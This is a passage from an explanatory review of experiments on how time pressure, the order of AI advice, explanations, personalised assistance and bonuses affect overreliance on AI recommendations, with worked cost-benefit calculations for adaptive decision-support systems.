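A chatbot's mistakes can also mislead doctors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct suggestions.

A chatbot doesn't necessarily save time. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a trial in which physicians with a chatbot made safer decisions than those without one but spent longer on each case. If some of the benefit came from the extra thinking, a deadline could remove that part of the benefit.

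### Which studies included a deadline?

| Study | Time limit | What the researchers varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown for half the images | AI help and time pressure |
| *Who Goes First?* | None | Order of advice |
| GP trials in Britain and Greece | None | No suggestions, early or late |
| Everett and colleagues | One hour for the session, none per case | Order of advice |

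None of these studies compared a recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus an explanation, so they can't show whether a deadline changes how useful an explanation is to professionals. They also can't show whether advice is better given before or after a professional's first judgement under a deadline, because the only study with a countdown always gave it two weeks after.

Researchers could study both questions with professionals. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020), 109 final-year medical students and clinicians had 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search the medical literature for each answer. Researchers could run a similar experiment with an AI in place of the search system and show its explanations to only some participants.

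### What simulations leave out

Very few field studies seem to have measured how long professionals spend on an AI's explanations. There is little or no published evidence of this kind from 2025 or 2026 for emergency departments, radiology departments or cybersecurity monitoring teams. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) say that research on language models in medicine has mostly tested whether the models' diagnoses are correct and has neglected how explanations affect physicians' decisions.

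Hospital software could record when a radiologist opens an explanation, when she signs her report and how many patients are waiting. Researchers could then compare her busy and quiet hours. They would need to account for differences between the cases, since patients may be sicker during busy periods. Until such studies exist, the evidence comes mainly from simulations, which differ from ordinary work.

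In a simulation, people can usually finish one case before starting the next, but an emergency doctor may have to leave an explanation halfway through to treat someone else. When she returns, she may remember the recommendation but not the reasons she was checking. Interruptions could therefore make a short explanation more useful than a detailed one, even if she spends the same total time on the case.

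The time pressure in practice also has a different source than in the experiment. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally have many specimens to get through rather than a time limit for each one. They can spend two minutes on a difficult image and save time on easy ones. Explanations may therefore be more useful in practice than they were in the experiment, because pathologists can choose to read them only when they have doubts.

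Responsibility for the outcome could make people check an AI's advice more carefully or make them more likely to follow it. The veterinary radiologists knew that their answers wouldn't affect the animals, so they may have checked less carefully than usual. But a doctor who could face a complaint might follow the AI because overruling it would be harder to justify if she turned out to be wrong.

People also learn what a tool is good for. Practice may make an explanation quicker to read, but regular users might learn to skip it. In *Who Goes First?*, the advice-first group found the AI useful more often than the other group did, and the gap grew during the experiment, from less than 10 percentage points for the first five X-rays to as much as 30 for the last five.

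## Tests of fitting the assistance to the person and the time available

A display can adapt its assistance to the person and the decision. The passport system could show its answer at once to an officer who usually checks it, and ask an officer who accepts almost everything to judge the faces first. It could save explanations for doubtful matches. Adaptive assistance would take a hurried person's time only where that is likely to improve the decision. Researchers have tested parts of the idea, mostly by varying when or whether people see the recommendation.

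### Who gains from judging first?

In the alien-medicine experiments, the order of advice made little difference to average scores, but people may have differed in ways the averages don't show. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they matched the AI's flawed recommendations. They then looked at the mixed condition under time pressure, where each person got advice-first on some puzzles and advice-second on others.

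On hard puzzles, people who overrelied more on the AI scored 70% with advice-second and 55% with advice-first, but advice-second took them longer. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way and were faster with advice-first. People who overrelied less did just as well on hard puzzles with advice-first as with advice-second, and advice-first was faster.

A gain of 15 points could easily justify the delay. If overreliers took as long on hard puzzles as the hurried mixed group did on average (43 seconds with advice-first and 66 with advice-second), they would earn 0.13 fewer points a minute with advice-second but also miss 0.36 fewer. Advice-second would then be the better choice if missing a point did at least 0.4 times as much harm as earning one did good, compared with a threshold of 2.1 times for everyone together.

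But the evidence for the 15 points is thin. It comes from about 23 people, who each saw roughly four hard puzzles in each order. They were also classed as overreliers partly because they accepted flawed advice on these same puzzles, which could exaggerate how badly they did when the advice came first.

### Recognising an overrelier

A system can only adapt to a person's tendency if the tendency lasts. Swaroop and colleagues found that people's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without time pressure. The published statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. People who overrelied less in the first half also outscored the AI in the second, so their advantage didn't come only from how the researchers had sorted them.

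A calm trial run may not reveal how someone behaves in a hurry. In the experiment with alternating shifts, behaviour in the first shift predicted behaviour in the other three if the first shift had clocks, but not if it didn't. Only 41 people started without clocks, so the result for that group is uncertain.

Overreliers also seemed to answer faster, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. For people under time pressure, the paper gives a correlation of −0.04 between overreliance and response time, with a p-value of 0.0008. In a sample of that size, a correlation of −0.04 would have a p-value of about 0.6, and a p-value of 0.0008 would require a correlation of about −0.28. The −0.04 may be a regression slope. If so, faster people probably did overrely more, but the paper doesn't establish how closely speed and overreliance were related.

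None of the personality traits measured by questionnaire significantly predicted overreliance, although self-rated performance under time pressure came close (p = 0.051). These correlations don't match their p-values either.

### When help comes and goes

An adaptive system shows some kinds of help only some of the time, which can change how people use that help. Without time pressure, people in the mixed condition overrelied on advice-first recommendations more than people who got them for every puzzle (p = 0.001). Earlier researchers had called this a scarcity effect. A system that hides its weakest recommendations could therefore make people less critical of the rest.

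Swaroop and colleagues found no significant scarcity effect when people were under time pressure. They suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity added nothing more, but they don't report directly testing whether time pressure changed the scarcity effect. In the experiment with alternating shifts, the mixed group overrelied more than the advice-first group even under time pressure, though this difference could be due to chance. Designers therefore can't safely assume that scarcity has no effect on people in a hurry.

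### A personalised rule tested under time pressure

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adapting AI assistance to a person's overreliance works. To identify overreliers quickly, the researchers first used probe questions, which were puzzles where the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong. In an experiment with 147 people, answers to two probes identified whether someone was an overrelier with 92% accuracy. Adding response times or personality scores didn't improve the accuracy.

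The 92% may be too high. According to the paper's methods, the researchers grouped people by their overreliance during the first half of the session, which is also when people saw the probes. If so, the probes would have helped define the groups they were supposed to predict.

The second experiment had 526 participants, all under time pressure. After two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, the system sorted each person into a group and switched to one of four policies:

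- The personalised policy gave overreliers advice-first when the recommendation was at least workable, and no AI help when it was wrong. It gave everyone else advice-first, except on easy puzzles with workable recommendations, where it used advice-second.
- The maladaptive policy gave each group the other group's rule.
- The advice-first policy always showed the recommendation with the puzzle.
- The random policy chose between advice-first, advice-second and no AI for each puzzle.

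| Policy | Overreliers: score relative to AI | Overreliers: seconds | Others: score relative to AI | Others: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| Maladaptive | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| Advice-first | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
| Random | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

Overreliers scored significantly higher with the personalised policy than with any of the others. The other participants didn't score higher with it, and they were significantly slower than with either the maladaptive or the advice-first policy. Across all participants, the personalised and advice-first groups both scored 0.04 above the AI, but the personalised group took about four seconds longer per puzzle.

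Together, the personalised and maladaptive policies show what would have happened if everyone had been treated as an overrelier, because overreliers got that treatment under the first policy and everyone else got it under the second. Those two groups combined scored about 0.06 above the AI at about 36 seconds per puzzle, compared with 0.04 at 42 seconds under the personalised policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence for hiding wrong recommendations from everybody than for treating people differently.

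But hiding wrong recommendations is only easy when the system can identify them. The researchers assumed that the AI was uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong and certain otherwise. Suppose an AI is wrong about 20 of 100 cases, and a person accepts every recommendation she sees but gets half the cases right when she decides alone. Hiding exactly those 20 recommendations gives her about 10 more right answers. If the system instead hides 15 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, she gets about 15 of those 30 cases right, the same number as if she had seen and accepted all 30 recommendations.

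The earlier analysis suggested giving overreliers advice-second on hard puzzles, but the rule never did this, and the idea is still untested. The explanation always came with the recommendation, so neither experiment can show when an explanation alone is worth the time.

#### Why the careful participants slowed down

Swaroop and colleagues think that early adaptation stopped some people from learning to use the AI well. In the first experiment, everyone had a random mix of assistance for ten minutes. The less reliant participants seem to have learned to verify recommendations, since they later matched 58% of the workable but inferior ones and only 22% of the wrong ones. In the second experiment, those on the random policy similarly matched 18% of wrong recommendations, while those on the personalised policy matched 41%. Some of them verified the advice, some accepted it too readily, and some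 ignored it and took much longer.

Adapting assistance is harder than choosing the right help for a fixed type of person, because the help someone gets early on can change how she uses the AI later. A rule based on past data may therefore stop suiting people once they start working under it.

Probe questions also have drawbacks outside the laboratory. A deliberately wrong recommendation about a real patient could do harm. If the patient is invented, the doctor might notice and behave differently. In a busy clinic, probes would take time from real cases.

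#### Systems that learn what helps

A system can try different kinds of help and learn which work, instead of following a fixed rule. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool that does this separately for each person. They found that personalisation beats a single policy for some patterns of expertise but not others. Someone who is good at one part of a job and poor at another has more to gain from personalisation than someone who needs the same help throughout.

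According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, a team led by Zana Buçinca tested a similar system in two experiments with 316 and 964 people. Participants chose exercise programmes for invented patients. The system gave a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer, depending on the person's skill, how much they enjoyed thinking hard, and the AI's confidence. When the researchers trained it to maximise accuracy, people made significantly better decisions than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation. This result is more encouraging for adaptation, but the report mentions no deadline.

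*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a system that estimates how much the user trusts the AI at each moment. Adapting the assistance to this estimate reduced inappropriate reliance, and forcing people to pause at selected moments reduced overreliance. Pauses take up scarce time under a deadline, so the system would have to choose those moments well.

### Letting people choose their explanations

People might know better than a system when they need more information. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments that let participants choose the more transparent display for any mission in the vehicle-assignment task. The aid was right 80% of the time. The 73 students in the first experiment had up to 24 seconds to decide after a six-second preview, and the 88 in the second had up to 30 seconds in all.

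Participants chose the fuller display for 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Across both experiments, 33 people never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, participants preferred it for missions that looked difficult, but chose it about as often when a mistake would cost them more money as when it would cost less.

People were no more accurate when they could choose how much information to see than when the display was fixed at low or high transparency. In the first experiment, they also rated the work as more demanding when they could choose. The researchers suggest that people may not be good at judging when they need help. A mission's apparent difficulty is an imperfect guide, because the aid can also err on missions that look easy, where nothing prompts the person to ask for more information.

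Participants passed up the fuller display even though it appeared immediately and didn't clutter the screen. They might choose it less often under a tighter deadline, but neither experiment varied the time limit.

When the researchers pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones, they found that a fixed high-transparency display improved accuracy because people accepted more of the aid's good advice. People were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. An employer with a reliable aid and hurried staff might therefore do better to leave the fuller display on than to let staff choose, but shouldn't count on it to help them catch the aid's errors.

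### Paying people to think for themselves

Another approach is to change what people gain from thinking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself. If she wants to maximise her own payoff, she should accept whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

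Suppose a person would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving a problem, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 pence. If she would be right 80% of the time, she should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. If a deadline makes avoiding the effort worth 2 pence to her, 60% is enough. The researchers propose countering this incentive with a bonus for solving problems correctly without the AI. In the first case, a bonus of 1.25 pence would offset the effort, because she would earn it 80% of the time (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

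Whether this needs correcting depends on whether the effort affects only the worker. If it just makes her tired, her employer might want to pay her to think. If it delays other cases, her employer too may prefer to accept a slightly worse answer.

The researchers tested bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each image came with the AI's label and its confidence, but no explanation. Participants could accept the label or go to another screen and choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they chose the label themselves. A third earned 3 pence per right answer, plus a 6-pence bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low.

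| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers, approximately | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Wrong answers, approximately | 9.1 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved performance and the general bonus harmed it. But multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished shows that the general bonus produced the most right answers. The targeted bonus led to about 0.9 fewer right answers and 0.9 fewer wrong ones than no bonus, so it helps only if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right answer does good.

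The accuracy differences could also be due to chance. The researchers report a very small effect for the targeted bonus (0.09 standard deviations) with a test statistic of 5.04. With 60 people per group, an effect that small should give a statistic of about 0.5. Their weighting of the data may have made the sample seem much larger than it was. The most promising result, a rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually classify better than the AI, would have a p-value of about 0.17 by the same calculation.

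The fall in direct acceptance is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that people thought more. People could collect the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's label. Answers that fit this pattern made up 45% with the general bonus, 32% with the targeted one and 17% with none. Some of these people must have reached the same answer on their own, but others admitted that they copied it for the money.

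Everyone had the same five minutes, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses work better or worse under a tighter deadline.

### What an adaptive rule has to estimate

To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, a system needs to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong, how hard the case is, how the person uses advice and how much time they have left. None of the adaptive rules above took the remaining time into account. Even the time-allocation rule in *Deciding Fast and Slow* used only the AI's confidence.

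An invented example shows how these estimates combine. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 points, and each second of delay costs half a point because others are waiting. The AI has a 40% chance of being wrong. Asking an officer to judge first takes 14 more seconds and lets her correct an extra 30% of its errors. The delay gains 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12 points and costs 7, so it is worth 5 points. Now suppose one estimate is wrong:

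| The system's mistake | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts the AI's chance of error at 10% instead of 40% | Shows the recommendation at once | Forgoes 5 points |
| Takes a careful officer for an overrelier, when judging first would correct only 5% more errors | Asks her to judge first | Loses 5 points |
| Takes an easy case for a hard one, when judging first would correct only 10% more errors | Asks her to judge first | Loses 3 points |
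| Thinks she has 30 seconds left when she has 10 | Asks her to judge first | Loses up to 60 points |

The last mistake is by far the worst, because if she runs out of time without answering, she loses the 60% chance of being right that she would have had by accepting the recommendation. When the remaining time is uncertain, a system should therefore show its answer early, or at least before the deadline.

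The same calculation applies to explanations. If reading one takes 6 seconds and helps the officer correct 10% more of the AI's errors, it gains 4 points from the corrections and loses 3 from the time spent reading. If it reassures her so that she corrects 10% fewer, the total loss is 7 points. The system therefore also needs information about whether this person will check an explanation or only be reassured by it, and two probe questions about wrong recommendations wouldn't provide that.

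Teams could make some of these choices before the rush begins. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends that teams agree in advance how much information an AI system should give them as conditions change. This recommendation is based on earlier literature and workshops with experts, not on an experiment. A passport office could, for example, decide to show explanations automatically for low-confidence matches when the queue is short, and only on request when it is long. The system would still need a good estimate of its own confidence, but it could measure the queue directly.
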